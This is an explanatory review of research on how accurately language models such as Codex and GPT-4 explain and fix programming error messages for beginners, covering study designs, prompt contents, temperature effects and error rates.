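# How reliable are language models' explanations and fixes for programming error messages?

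## Why error messages confuse beginners and what a language model is asked to add

A programming error message is the text that a compiler or interpreter prints when code breaks the rules of its language or fails while running. A compiler translates a program into a form that a machine can run, while an interpreter, such as the standard one for Python, executes the program directly. Teachers and researchers have described these messages as an obstacle for students since at least 1965, according to *Using Large Language Models to Enhance Programming Error Messages* (Leinonen, Reeves and colleagues, 2022), the first published test of using a language model to improve them. A model used this way receives the student's code, usually with the error message. It returns an explanation of what is wrong and why, and in most cases a proposed change to the code (a fix), either of which can be wrong.

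### Where the compiler stops and where the mistake is

Before Python runs a file, it splits the whole text into tokens, which are the names, numbers, brackets and operators. It then tries to arrange the tokens into a tree that follows the language's grammar, a step called parsing. If the tokens don't fit the grammar, Python stops. UCB Urban Informatics' *Python error types* explains to beginners that no line of the file runs in this case, even if the rest is correct.

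The message therefore gives the place where parsing stopped, and the mistake may lie elsewhere. In a column on Python, 鈴木 (2022) shows this with two lines of code:

```
nums = [1, 3, 2, 5, 4, 8, 10
min(nums)
```

The list on line 1 lacks its closing bracket, but Python 3.9 reports "invalid syntax" on line 2. Python ignores line breaks inside an open bracket, because programmers often spread a long list over several lines, so it reads line 2 as a continuation of the list. The parser detects an error only when it reaches the word `min` on line 2, because a name cannot directly follow the number 10. A beginner who trusts the message will study `min(nums)` and find nothing wrong with it.

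The Python documentation's *Errors and Exceptions* states that the place marked in an error message is not always the place to fix. Tobias Kohn, a computer scientist at Cambridge, argued at a seminar that sometimes there is no single place to fix (proceedings in Becker, Denny and colleagues, 2022, *The Human Factors Impact of Programming Error Messages*). If a student spells a variable differently where it is declared and where it is used, either spelling could be the intended one. Kohn prefers to treat most such errors as inconsistencies between parts of the code rather than as mistakes in one place.

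The wording of error messages is another difficulty for beginners. When a closing quotation mark is missing, Python 3.9 prints "EOL while scanning string literal". Zingaro, writing for new learners, cites "EOL", which stands for "end of line", as an example of jargon. A string literal is text in quotation marks.

An error message can also be accurate without addressing what the student has misunderstood. Denny, Luxton-Reilly and Carpenter (2014), in *Enhancing Syntax Error Messages Appears Ineffectual*, give an example from Java. One student writes `int z = int x;` and another writes `Math.min(int x, int y)`. The word `int` declares a variable as a whole number, and it doesn't belong before `x` or `y` here. The compiler gives both students the same instruction, to delete the token `int`. That is a good edit, but it doesn't explain to the second student how to pass values to a method, which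 that student probably hasn't grasped.

### Errors with a message and errors without one

Textbooks for beginners, such as Runestone Academy's *What could possibly go wrong?*, commonly sort errors into three types. The missing bracket is a compile-time error, which the compiler or interpreter reports before the program runs. If the student adds the bracket but types `min(num)` on the second line, the program passes the grammar check and starts to run, but stops with a run-time error because no variable is named `num`. Python then prints a traceback, which lists the function calls that led to the failure and ends with the type of error and a short description.

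If the student gets both lines right, the program runs to the end and computes the smallest number, 1, but displays nothing because no line prints the result. If the student wanted to see the number, this is a logic error, and it produces no error message. Only a test or a person who knows what the program should do can reveal it.

Whether an error belongs to the first or second type can depend on the language. A Java compiler rejects an undefined name before the program runs, while Python reports it only when that line runs. This difference alone may prevent results for one language from applying to another.

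How often students meet each type depends on how they work. *Do Enhanced Compiler Error Messages Help Students?* (Pettit, Homer and Gee, 2017) classified 36,050 submissions to a first university course in C++. Of these, 16.6% failed to compile, 3.7% failed while running and 47.9% ran but gave a wrong answer. These students could compile at home before submitting. In Denny and colleagues' study, students typed Java straight into a web page that recorded every attempt, and about 58% of submissions failed to compile.

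A compile-time error can also hide other mistakes in a program. Denny and colleagues describe a student who spent close to two hours submitting 31 versions of a method that tests whether the sum of two numbers is odd. The thirtieth had one compile-time error left, a result of the wrong type, but the student then abandoned that approach, and the last version was further from working. Because no version compiled, the student never learned that the logic was also wrong.

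### Sixty years of rewording

People have tried to improve error messages for almost as long as they have complained about them. Microsoft's *api usability is not just about the api itself* recounts that the designers of CORC, a language made at Cornell, were already working on clearer diagnostics in 1963. *DITRAN* describes an early Fortran compiler built around error checking, with aids for instructors. Later tools sit between the compiler and the student and produce enhanced error messages, which are reworded or extended by hand, by rule or, lately, with a language model. At the United States Military Academy, for example, a tool named Gauntlet searched Java code for common mistakes and described them in colloquial terms. Staff noticed better work and fewer visits during office hours. However, instructors had chosen the mistakes from experience, and Gauntlet turned out not to cover the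 ones students made most often.

In 2019 Brett Becker and eleven colleagues reviewed this research in a long report that drew on more than 300 papers. Wilson (2021), in a review that borrows the report's title, *Compiler Error Messages Considered Unhelpful*, lists the report's ten guidelines, which include more readable wording, examples of similar errors, hints or solutions, and a positive tone. Becker's group labelled each guideline by the kind of evidence behind it, with anecdote as one category. The labels matter because controlled studies had not given the clear support that teachers' impressions would suggest.

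Denny and colleagues ran one of the first careful trials. They studied 12,369 failed submissions from an earlier semester and wrote a program that recognised 53 types of error. The compiler's message alone was enough to identify the error in about 78% of cases, and adding patterns in the student's code raised that to 92%. For each type, the program showed the faulty line, a detailed explanation, and a small example of incorrect code beside its corrected version. The researchers then randomly assigned 41 students to see these messages and 42 to see the compiler's own.

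Students who saw enhanced messages did not differ significantly from the others in how many times in a row they failed to compile, in their total number of failures, or in the attempts they needed to clear the most common errors. They averaged fewer failing submissions, 67 against 80, but the numbers varied so much from student to student (the standard deviations were 69 and 86) that a trial of this size could easily miss a real reduction of a quarter. The trial is therefore only weak evidence that the messages had no effect, though it is better evidence that they had no dramatic effect.

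Pettit and colleagues had far more data but a weaker design, since they compared semesters with enhanced messages against earlier ones without. Overall, the student's next submission produced the same error after 13.71% of standard messages and 13.99% of enhanced ones. Within the four semesters that had enhanced messages, students repeated the error after 14.0% of the enhanced messages and 18.8% of the standard ones. This difference may not reflect a benefit from enhancement, because the tool enhanced only the most common errors and the rest may have been harder to repair. In the four earlier semesters, which had no enhanced messages, the rate was 11.4%. The results seem inconclusive, as the paper's subtitle describes them.

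Other studies had different results. In *Effective Compiler Error Message Enhancement for CS1 Students*, Becker, Iwashima and colleagues (2016) analysed almost 50,000 errors made by about 200 Java students and found that those who saw enhanced messages made fewer errors. Prather, Pettit and colleagues (2017) described the conflicting findings, then watched 31 students think aloud as they worked. Most read the enhanced messages and generally made effective changes, though the quantitative results again showed no substantial gain in learning. A year later, Becker, Goslin and Glanville gave students a debugging test and found that enhanced messages increased the number of errors students repaired but didn't change the number of non-compiling submissions or the scores. They concluded that the effect is probably real but weak, so whether a study detects it may depend on what it measures.

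*Error Message Readability and Novice Debugging Performance* (Denny, Prather and Becker, 2020) reports the most favourable result. Small effects are hard to detect in ordinary coursework because every student makes different mistakes, so this experiment gave more than 700 students the same faulty code, with the same errors, and assigned the messages at random. Students with the more readable messages finished debugging significantly faster and rated the messages as more useful. The finding applies to people in the very early stages of learning a new language who are repairing code that someone else supplied. It does not establish that they would make fewer errors in their own programs. *Learning From Errors* (2021) found that enhanced messages neither reduced errors nor improved debugging in a Python course for 68 middle-school students.

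These results suggest that clearer wording probably helps beginners get past a given error somewhat faster, but there is little evidence that it changes how they do over a whole course. Leinonen and colleagues call the evidence for enhanced messages "not overwhelming", even though stronger evidence would have supported their own work.

Python's standard error messages have improved. For the two-line program above, Python 3.10, released in October 2021, points at line 1 and prints "'[' was never closed". *What's New In Python 3.10* lists many such changes, including a hint about a forgotten comma and suggestions for misspelt names. Real Python's *Python 3.14 Preview* lists ten more in that version. If a programmer used to Java or JavaScript calls `.push` on a list, the October 2026 release suggests `.append`, which it looks up in a fixed table, according to *What's new in Python 3.15*. These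 improvements are still rules that cover only the cases someone foresaw, but they raise the standard that a language model has to beat. The 2022 study used messages from Python 3.6, some of which a student today would never see.

### What a language model does

Rules take work to write, and each covers only one type of error in one language. A language model could make them unnecessary, because it can respond to any code and any message. In training, its developers feed it large amounts of writing and code, and adjust its internal numbers until it gives high probability to the token (a word or a piece of one) that actually comes next. To answer a prompt, which is the text a user or a tool sends it, the model calculates probabilities for the next token, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Further training makes helpful and correct answers more likely. But this procedure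 doesn't check an explanation against what the student's program does unless someone connects the model to a tool that runs code, so a false explanation can read as smoothly as a true one. For example, a prompt that contains "line 2" and "invalid syntax" resembles many texts that go on to discuss a fault on line 2, so a fluent paragraph about the correct use of `min` would be a plausible continuation even though it would be wrong. Leinonen and colleagues noticed that the incorrect answers they collected were as confident in tone as the correct ones.

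### Three questions with separate answers

For the two-line program, a correct explanation says that the list on line 1 has no closing bracket. Judging whether an explanation is correct usually takes a reader who understands the code, because a compiler can't check an explanation written in English.

A machine can partly check whether a fix works, but "works" can mean three increasingly strict things: the fix removes the reported error, lets the program run to the end, or makes it do what the exercise requires. For example, a model might propose a comma after the 10 and a closing bracket after `min(nums)`. The compile-time error disappears, but the program then fails as it runs because it calls `min` on a list that does not exist yet.

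A correct fix can come with a false explanation, and readers may not mind. In 2018, Titus Barik and colleagues asked 68 professional developers to compare pairs of compiler messages. When neither message offered a solution, the developers preferred the better-argued one, but they would accept a poor argument if a solution came with it. That may be reasonable for a professional in a hurry, but a student is supposed to learn why the error occurred.

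To test whether students do better, researchers have measured time-to-fix (the time from first seeing a failing program until it is repaired), repeated errors and later scores. Correct output doesn't guarantee a gain. Santos and Becker (2024) found that correct fixes from GPT-4 rarely made students faster. Students' own opinions aren't enough to show a gain either. When Pettit and colleagues surveyed students, 22 of the 28 who replied said that the enhanced messages had helped them see how to fix the problem.

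## The first test: Codex on nine hard Python messages

The first figures on how often a language model explains a Python error correctly, and how often its fix is right, date from October 2022. Leinonen and colleagues gave 27 faulty programs to OpenAI's Codex, and two researchers judged its explanations and fixes. No students took part, so the study could not measure whether correct output helps anyone learn. Codex was a version of the general language model GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on 159 gigabytes of code from over 50 million public projects, according to *Computing Education in the Era of Generative AI* (Denny, Prather and colleagues, 2023).

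### How the researchers produced and judged 81 outputs

The researchers chose nine error messages that earlier work had found least readable. In one of those studies, *On Designing Programming Error Messages for Novices* (Denny, Prather and colleagues, 2021), beginners rated messages, and length, jargon, sentence structure and vocabulary all affected readability. Hard-to-read messages are not necessarily the ones students see most, so the results do not estimate how often Codex would have failed in an ordinary class.

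For each message, the team wrote three programs that produce it. One was often only a few lines long, one used functions and text strings, and one used a library, such as PyGame for making games. The prompt contained the program, then Python's error message, then a line that began "Plain English explanation" and mentioned the cause of the error and how to fix it. Codex then continued the text.

The team tried five wordings of that last line and kept the one that produced the fewest empty responses, 4 out of 81. The two wordings phrased as questions produced 16 and 27. Codex was built to continue a document, and an explanation may follow a heading more reliably than it follows a question. The team did not compare how accurate the answers were, so one of the rejected wordings might have given better explanations.

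They ran each of the 27 programs through Codex three times, which produced 81 outputs. One run used a temperature of 0, the setting that gives the least random output, and two used the default of 0.7.

Two of the researchers, both experienced in teaching introductory programming, then answered seven yes/no questions about every output:

- Is it comprehensible?
- Does it contain unnecessary content, such as repeated sentences?
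- Does it contain an explanation of the error message?
- Is the explanation correct?
- Does it contain a fix?
- Is the fix correct?
- Is it an improvement on the original message for a novice?

They judged three examples together and then worked through the full set separately. Their inter-rater agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.83. Kappa takes the agreement that two raters reached, subtracts the agreement they would reach by chance, and divides the result by the largest value it could have had:

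κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two raters would agree half the time by chance, for instance, a kappa of 0.83 means they agreed on about 91% of their judgements. This is high, but the figure pools all seven questions, and raters can probably agree more easily on whether an output contains a fix than on whether it would help a novice.

### What the percentages are percentages of

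Two people rated each output, so the results are shares of 162 ratings. The paper breaks down the temperature results by type of program, and the two right-hand columns below combine the types.

| Share of ratings that answered "yes" | All outputs | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensible | 88% | 100% | 81% |
| Unnecessary content | 32% | 19% | 39% |
| Contains an explanation | 84% | 100% | 76% |
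| Explanation correct | 48% | 67% | 39% |
| Contains a fix | 70% | 76% | 67% |
| Fix correct | 33% | 41% | 29% |
| Improvement on the original | 54% | 74% | 44% |

The 33% is a share of all ratings, including the 30% that recorded no fix. Converted back into counts, the percentages mean that the raters found a fix 113 times and judged it correct 53 times, so 47% of the fixes that Codex offered were correct. The raters found an explanation 136 times and judged it correct 78 times, or 57%.

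A student with a broken program would receive a correct fix 33% of the time, which is the figure a teacher needs when deciding whether to install such a tool. For a student deciding whether to trust a fix, the relevant figure is 47%, the share of fixes offered that were correct. If a tool could recognise and withhold some of the wrong fixes, the 47% would rise without any improvement in the model, but the 33% would stay the same because students would receive no more correct fixes than before.

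In the 33% figure, a missing fix and a wrong fix also count equally as failures. A student who gets no fix still has Python's own message and has lost only a few seconds, while a student who gets a wrong one may spend several attempts changing a correct part of the program.

The paper does not give the share of outputs in which the explanation and the fix were both correct, but it can't be more than the 33% that had a correct fix.

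The raters judged 54% of outputs an improvement but credited only 48% with a correct explanation. The gap is widest for "EOL while scanning string literal", Python 3.6's message for a missing quotation mark. Only 22% of ratings for that message recorded a correct explanation, but 50% recorded an improvement, so in at least 28% of them the rater preferred an output with a wrong or missing explanation to Python's message. Leinonen and colleagues attribute some of these judgements to one rater, who sometimes accepted an output that pointed students in the right direction even if its explanation was faulty. The 54% is therefore a lenient measure, and quoting it as an accuracy rate would be a mistake.

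### Temperature made a large difference

Raters judged the explanation correct 67% of the time at temperature 0 and 39% of the time at 0.7. The overall figure of 48% is closer to the lower one because the study included two outputs at 0.7 for every one at 0. A teacher who changed the default temperature to 0 would have received correct explanations noticeably more often than the overall figure suggests.

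At temperature 0, a model always picks the most probable next token. At 0.7, it sometimes picks a less probable one, and the rest of the text builds on that choice, so one wrong word near the start can lead to a whole paragraph about the wrong fault. *A Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants for Code Comprehension* (2025) also lists lower randomness among the things that improve explanations of error messages, but adds that occasional inaccuracies persist.

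Lowering the temperature improved the fixes less. Of the fixes Codex offered, 54% were correct at temperature 0 and 43% at 0.7. A low temperature also can't help when the most probable continuation is wrong, because the model will then return much the same wrong answer every time.

There were only 27 outputs at temperature 0, but explanations and fixes were both more often correct at 0 for all three types of program, so the difference is unlikely to come from one unusual group. The type of program seems to have mattered less. Codex did somewhat worse overall on programs with functions and strings, while its explanations for programs that used libraries were the best at temperature 0 and the worst at 0.7. That reversal may well be noise, since there were only nine outputs per type at temperature 0.

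### The best and worst messages

| Python 3.6 message | Explanation correct | Contains a fix | Fix correct | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| can't assign to function call | 83% | 72% | 28% | 78% |
| (unicodeerror) 'unicodeescape' codec can't decode bytes | 72% | 78% | 56% | 67% |
| positional argument follows keyword argument | 61% | 78% | 39% | 56% |
| unindent does not match any outer indentation level | 56% | 67% | 28% | 56% |
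| invalid token | 50% | 83% | 44% | 78% |
| EOF while scanning triple-quoted string literal | 44% | 89% | 33% | 44% |
| illegal target for annotation | 33% | 50% | 28% | 33% |
| EOL while scanning string literal | 22% | 67% | 17% | 50% |
| unexpected EOF while parsing | 11% | 44% | 22% | 22% |

Each row is based on nine outputs, so judging one output differently would change a figure by 11 percentage points. Small differences between rows are meaningless, but the gap between 83% and 11% is too large to dismiss.

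Codex did best at explaining "can't assign to function call", yet raters found a correct fix in only 28% of their ratings for that message. This error occurs when a student puts a function call on the left of an equals sign, as in `total(x) = 5`. The message is almost an explanation in itself, so a model that rephrases it will usually be right. To fix the program, one has to know whether the student meant to create a variable, compare two values or define a function, and one can't tell that from the line alone.

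Codex had its highest rate of correct fixes, 56%, on the "unicodeescape" message. One program that triggers it contains the text `"C:\Users"`. In a Python string, a backslash followed by a capital U begins a numerical code for a character, and `sers` is not such a code. Codex's output explained that the backslash has a special meaning and recommended typing it twice. This is correct, and the researchers considered the output good enough to show to students unchanged. The cause is the same in nearly every program that produces this message, which may be why Codex handled it comparatively well.

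Missing quotation marks had the lowest rate of correct fixes, 17%. Codex's output often placed the missing mark at the wrong end of the string, and sometimes was about parentheses instead. Python reports the same error for `print(hello")` and `print("hello)`, because in both cases it takes the one quotation mark as the start of a string that never ends. Telling which mark is missing requires looking at the word `hello` and considering what the student wanted to print.

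For "unexpected EOF while parsing", Codex gave correct fixes more often (22%) than correct explanations (11%), so at least some of the correct fixes must have come with a wrong explanation or none. Anyone who checked these outputs only by applying the fix would have accepted them.

### Two programs and the same wrong diagnosis

One of the programs behind that message loads PyGame, opens a game window, gives it a title and then breaks off two lines into its main function:

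```
def main():
    while True:
```

The last line opens a loop, and the colon means that the lines to repeat must come next, indented further than `while`. Python 3.6 reached the end of the file ("EOF") without finding any. According to Codex's output, the code was "not indented enough" and the student should add spaces or tabs to the start of each line. Doing this would leave the loop empty and cause a new error, because Python does not allow the first line of a program to be indented.

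Leinonen and colleagues also print a correct explanation of the same message. That program makes the same mistake, ending with an `if` line and nothing after it, and Codex generated the explanation that another line of code has to follow the colon. The 11% for this message is 2 ratings out of 18. If both raters accepted this explanation, the other eight explanations were all wrong or missing.

The other failure concerns a function that checks a password, with two keywords wrongly capitalised. The program calls it with a wrong password, and the body of the function has two lines:

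```
  If (input == "s3cr37"): print("You are in!")
  Else: print("Wrong password!")
```

Python treats capital and small letters as different, so `If` is not the keyword `if`, and with brackets after it, it looks like a function call. Python then reads the colon as the start of a type annotation, a feature introduced in Python 3.6. *PEP 526* (Gonzalez, House and colleagues, 2016) proposed these annotations, which let programmers note a variable's type after a colon, as in `some_number: int`. Whatever comes before the colon has to be something that can hold a value. A function call can't, so Python reports "illegal target for annotation". The message accurately describes how Python read the line, but it is useless to a beginner who has never heard of annotations.

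Codex's output again attributed the error to indentation and recommended four spaces. The program uses two, which Python accepts, so the student would see the same message after changing to four.

The correct fix is to write both keywords in lowercase. If a student changed only `If`, the keyword in the reported line, the program would run without an error message but still contain a logic error. `Else` is a valid variable name, so Python would read that line as a variable annotation. *some problems for an introductory python test* (Ewing, 2021) shows the same behavior with the similar line `if0: print('yes!')`. Python does not evaluate variable annotations inside a function, so the program would print no message for a wrong password.

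The researchers found that Codex repeatedly gave indentation as the cause, both for unfinished programs and for wrongly capitalised keywords. They did not investigate why. Indentation often causes trouble in Python, so Codex's training text probably mentioned it often, which would make it a likely continuation when the code offered no stronger cue. Novices already struggle with indentation, and advice to re-indent a correctly indented program could mislead them about how it works.

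These two answers were wrong, but their confident tone would not warn a student of that. In one rare case where the output did express doubt, Codex had correctly explained that an unclosed string needed three single quotation marks at the end, but the output also included the statement "this is not a correct explanation".

### "Not yet ready"

Leinonen and colleagues concluded that such explanations and fixes were "not yet ready for production use in introductory programming classes". They were concerned that students might treat faulty output as authoritative and try to repair their programs in ways that do not help. The study did not test this concern, since no student had seen the output, but the high error rates make it reasonable.

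They still thought the output could be useful if students knew that a model had written it and that it might be wrong. They also proposed a two-tier system that would use the model for the messages it handles well and other help for the rest, such as explanations an instructor had approved in advance or help from other students. They expected any such help to be temporary, because students must eventually learn to read the original messages.

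All seven researchers also helped write the 2023 article by Denny and colleagues, which had ten authors and repeats that someone would have to check the fixes before students see them. Its summary of the Codex study mentions that most inputs received an explanation and that most explanations were comprehensible, but omits the 48% and the 33%. A reader who knew the study only from that summary could easily overestimate how well Codex did.

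The test programs were probably easier for Codex than students' programs would have been. The researchers wrote them themselves, kept most of them short and put a single error in each, while students' programs are messier and often contain several errors. The prompt, however, may have worsened Codex's results. It asked for the explanation and the fix together and included no few-shot examples, which are worked examples that show a model what a good answer looks like. Earlier research had found that even a few of these can drastically improve results.

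The use of Python 3.6 mainly affects the comparison with the original message. The team chose it to reproduce the messages from the earlier readability studies. One of them, "invalid token", appeared in some of the programs because a whole number began with a zero. In newer versions of Python, the message is instead that leading zeros are not permitted. According to the Python documentation, since version 3.10 an error about an unclosed string points to where the string starts, and many indentation errors name the statement that needs an indented block after it. Codex would have had more trouble improving on these newer messages. Both raters also knew Python well and had the program in front of them, and they judged on novices' behalf how useful the output would be.

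The figures describe a model that has long been superseded. Leinonen and colleagues presented the study at a computing education conference on 17 March 2023, and OpenAI's *Deprecations*, a list of retired models, gives 23 March as the shutdown date for the version of Codex they had used. According to a notice to customers, which a user copied into the forum thread *Who is still using Codex?*, OpenAI shut it down because the newer GPT-3.5 models had progressed on coding tasks. Researchers kept some access for a while, though Denny and colleagues already advised them to use newer tools such as GPT-4, which were often better with code. OpenAI has since scheduled GPT-4 for shutdown too, on 23 October 2026. The results are still useful as a baseline for later models, which is how Leinonen and colleagues had offered them.

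## How the contents of the prompt change the answer

Leinonen and colleagues included the program, Python's error message and a line asking for an explanation in every prompt, so their results can't show how much the answer depended on each. Later studies left out the code or the message, or added other information, such as the values of variables while the program ran. The code made the largest difference, and some of the additions made the answers worse.

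### One message with several possible causes

Widjojo and Treude (2023), in *Addressing Compiler Errors*, use this Java program as an example:

```
public class test
{
    public static void main(String[] args)
    {
        System.ouch.println("Hello, World!");
    }
}
```

The Java compiler error "test.java:5: error: cannot find symbol" means that line 5 contains a name the compiler doesn't recognise. The student may have misspelt the name, forgotten to declare a variable, declared it inside a different block of code, or left out the line that imports a library. These mistakes all produce the same message but need different fixes.

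A model that receives only this message can't tell which mistake the student made. In Widjojo and Treude's experiment, models that weren't given the code often listed common causes, which did not always include the real one. A model that also receives the program can find `System.ouch` on line 5 and propose `System.out`, which is how Java programs usually print text.

An error message may include some of the code. After the line quoted above, the Java compiler normally prints line 5 and the unknown name, `ouch`, so a student who pastes the whole output gives the model enough to find the mistake. But one line isn't always enough. For the Python list with the missing bracket, Python 3.9 marks the line `min(nums)`, which contains no mistake, and a model would have to see the line before it to find the error.

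### How much the source code helps

Widjojo and Treude collected 100 Java programs with compile-time errors. Fifty-five came from Blackbox, which records the work of people using the teaching software BlueJ. Another 27 came from three people doing exercises, and the researchers wrote the remaining 18 to cover other common errors. The median program was 16 lines long.

The researchers pasted each error message into ChatGPT with and without the full program, and asked either "What does the error mean?" or "How can I fix the error?". They did this with both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and kept the first answer to each prompt, which gave 800 answers.

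| Share of answers rated useful | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Message only, "What does the error mean?" | 72% | 82% |
| Message only, "How can I fix the error?" | 75% | 84% |
| Message and code, "What does the error mean?" | 87% | 100% |
| Message and code, "How can I fix the error?" | 90% | 100% |

Adding the code improved the results for both models and both questions. The wording of the question mattered much less. A gap of two or three percentage points means little when only 100 errors were tested, and GPT-4 did equally well on both questions once it had the code.

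An answer counted as useful if it identified the cause and gave a clear fix, but also if it gave only general help, such as a list of common causes for the student to sort through, so the 100% is not an accuracy rate. The study also covered only the first compile-time error in each program. One of GPT-4's fixes removed that error but made the program crash when it ran.

In *Always Provide Context* (Santos, Prasad and Becker, 2023), experts rated GPT-4's answers to novices' Java errors by a stricter standard. In that study, according to *Debugging Without Error Messages* (Salmon, Hammer and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 gave a perfect fix for 11% of the errors when it had only the message and for 79% when it also had the code.

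The 11% and the 84% in the table both describe GPT-4 without the code. The two studies used different programs, but most of the gap probably comes from their different standards for judging answers. A list of common causes can be useful by Widjojo and Treude's definition, but it can't be a perfect fix. It also helps a beginner less than an experienced programmer, because the beginner has to work out which cause applies.

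GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are old models, but sending the code should also help newer ones, because no model can recover the name on line 5 from an error message that doesn't contain it.

The source of the programs also affected the results. When the prompt included the code, GPT-3.5's answers were useful for all 18 programs that the researchers wrote, but for only 21 or 22 of the 27 that people wrote while doing exercises. This supports the suspicion that tests on researchers' own programs, like those in the Codex study, make a model look more reliable than it would be in a class.

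Adding code had the opposite effect on web searches. Widjojo and Treude also used Google to search Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. When they searched with only the error message, the first result was useful for 57 of the 100 errors. When they added the code around the faulty line, this fell to 22. Adding just the faulty line cut the median number of results from 32,400 to 471. A search engine looks for pages that share words with the query, and few pages contain a particular student's variable names. Students who have learned to search for the message alone would therefore have to learn to include code when they ask a language model.

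### When the compiler's message helps and when it misleads

Salmon and colleagues left the error message out of the prompt, since a message that confuses a student might also confuse a model. They gave 40 faulty programs to GPT-3.5 and compared an ordinary prompt with one that contained a worked example. They also tested a version of the model after fine-tuning, which means training it further on examples of the task. They examined how accurate, relevant and wordy the explanations were. All three set-ups omitted the message, so the comparison can't show how much including it would have helped.

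There is some evidence that including the error message in the prompt adds little for compile-time errors. Salmon and colleagues mention an earlier repair tool that gained only 2.7% from adding Java's error messages. This is plausible, because the compiler works out its message from the code, which the model also has. With the message, the model still doesn't have to detect the error itself, and if a program has several mistakes, the message shows which one stopped the compiler first.

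*From LLMs to Agents in Programming* (2026) reports a larger gain when models could use a compiler's error messages to revise their own programs. The score of Alibaba's Qwen 3 rose from 18.0% without a compiler to 97.4% with one. Part of the gain may come from trying again, because the models without a compiler did not get the same repeated attempts. The researchers also checked the results by their similarity to reference solutions instead of running them. Models repaired simple errors such as undeclared names but struggled with several errors at once.

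Run-time errors are different because they can depend on things outside the code, such as what the user typed or which files exist. In those cases, the message records something that happened on the student's computer, which a model could not be sure of from the code alone.

An error message can mislead when it describes a later consequence of the mistake. *Cracking the Code* (Ippisch, Haensch and colleagues, 2024) includes such a case among five typical beginners' errors in R, a language for statistics. The student's three-line script loads a table of 32 cars, adds a column of weights called `weight_kg`, and then squares those weights to fill another column.

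All three lines are correct, but R users often run selected lines of a script, and this student has skipped the second one, so the column `weight_kg` does not exist. R reports "replacement has 0 rows, data has 32". Someone who reads the script and the message would probably look for a fault in the third line. To find the real cause, they would have to check which columns the table has.

GPT-3.5 received the message along with information about the student's R session, including the data, so it could have checked. Across five prompts, each tried ten times, GPT-3.5 described this error correctly in only 14 of 50 answers. It correctly described the other four errors, which included a misspelt variable and a package the student had not loaded, in 196 of 200 answers.

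Three of the five prompts listed what the model should examine, such as the script, the data and the loaded packages. For the skipped line, these prompts produced 4 correct descriptions out of 30, compared with 10 out of 20 for the prompts without a list. Ippisch and colleagues suggest that naming every source of information confuses the model. Their evidence comes almost entirely from the skipped line. For the other four errors, the prompts with a list produced 119 correct descriptions out of 120, and the others produced 77 out of 80. It would be risky to treat this as a general rule for writing prompts, especially for newer models.

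### Line numbers and the values of variables

A message that refers to line 5 helps only if the model can tell which line that is. Code copied from an editor has no line numbers, so the model has to count. Some prompts make counting unnecessary. *Beyond the Traceback* (Moraru, Biswas and Gadiraju, 2026) added line numbers to the code in its prompts, and the prompts of *dcc --help*, a tool for students of C, include the location of the error. It is unclear how much this information improves the answers, because the main comparisons of prompts vary other things.

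Including the values of variables in the prompt should help most when the error message omits them. For instance, Python's "list index out of range" doesn't include the index or the length of the list. If the prompt adds that `i` was 5 and the list had five items, the likely cause is that the program counted one step too far, since Python numbers the items from 0 to 4.

Researchers have mostly tested a much longer record, called an execution trace, which lists the lines that ran and every change to a variable. In *Towards Effectively Leveraging Execution Traces for Program Repair with Code LLMs*, Haque, Babkin and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 faulty programs, each with a test it failed, first without a trace and then with one. They counted a fix as correct if it passed all the tests.

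On Python programs written by students, 79.1% of GPT-4's fixes were correct without the trace and 73.7% with it. On two other collections of programs, GPT-4 did two or three percentage points better with the trace. GPT-3.5 produced fewer correct fixes with the trace on all three collections.

Trace length may be part of the problem. Some traces had more than 10,000 entries, and on two of the three collections the failed fixes tended to come from prompts with longer traces. The third collection, the students' programs, did not follow this pattern, so length can't explain the whole result. The most consistent improvement came when Haque and colleagues first had a version of GPT-4 shorten the trace.

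Newer work also supports using short traces. *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures* (2026) compares repair prompts with no trace, one trace and all available traces. On every benchmark, prompts with one trace led to more repaired programs than prompts with all of them. The clearest effect of including one trace was that the model stopped resubmitting the same faulty code. But the gain was negligible on one set of 175 problems, where accuracy was 51.7% without a trace, 52.1% with one and 50.9% with all.

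Traces helped more in a system that repairs bugs in Defects4J, a collection of real faults from Java projects. In *From Guessing to Seeing* (2026), several instances of a model use run-time values to debate possible repairs. Without these values, the number of correct fixes dropped to 154, which was still 50.9% more than the baseline. A model may gain more from run-time values in a large project than in a student's 20-line program, where it can often work them out by reading the code.

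These experiments are only indirect evidence about error messages, because they measured fixes, not explanations, and many of the programs gave a wrong result without crashing. A few values from the moment of a crash might well be more useful than a full trace, but the experiments did not test that.

### The assignment, a solution and worked examples

Some mistakes can't be fixed with confidence without knowing what the program is for. With `total(x) = 5`, for example, the student's intention may be clear from the assignment text but not from the code and error message alone.

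The assignment matters even more for logic errors, which produce no message. The prompts in *A Classroom Study of LLM-Generated Feedback Intervention in Introductory Programming* (2026) give the model only the problem and the student's code. One prompt asks for a test that the code would fail, with no explanation. The other asks for a brief hint about one important issue, without suggesting changes to the code. Instructions like these affect how much help a student gets, even when the model has the same information.

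A reference solution gives the model a working program to compare with the student's. The prompt in *Humanizing Automated Programming Feedback* (2025) contains more than most: the problem description, the failed tests, the faulty program and a fixed version. A fixed version of the student's own program keeps the student's approach, but a person or a model has to produce it first. A teacher's solution is easier to supply, but if the student solved the problem another way, the model may recommend changes to parts that already work.

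The model can supply some of this context itself. In *Code Summaries as Diagnostic Context for LLM-Based Program Repair* (2025), a model summarises the faulty program, then uses the summary to repair it. Summaries that addressed the error worked better than general ones and improved repair by 5% on average over asking for a fix directly. The method worked less well when models repaired programs they had written. A summary adds no new facts, and a wrong one could lead the model further from the mistake.

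Few-shot examples show the model how long an explanation should be, what tone to use and whether to reveal the fix, but they contain no information about the student's program. An example about an unrelated error might suggest the wrong diagnosis, and some tools choose examples that resemble the student's error.

### Small models trained to explain errors

Fine-tuning can teach a model from thousands of examples, far more than would fit in a prompt. This lets a university use small models that run on its own computers. Lee Solano, Koutcheme and colleagues (2025) give two main reasons to do this in *Narrowing the Gap*. Using a company's model means sending students' code to outside servers, which raises privacy concerns, and the fees can be significant for a large course. The company's service may also fail or limit requests, and the model's behaviour may change during the term.

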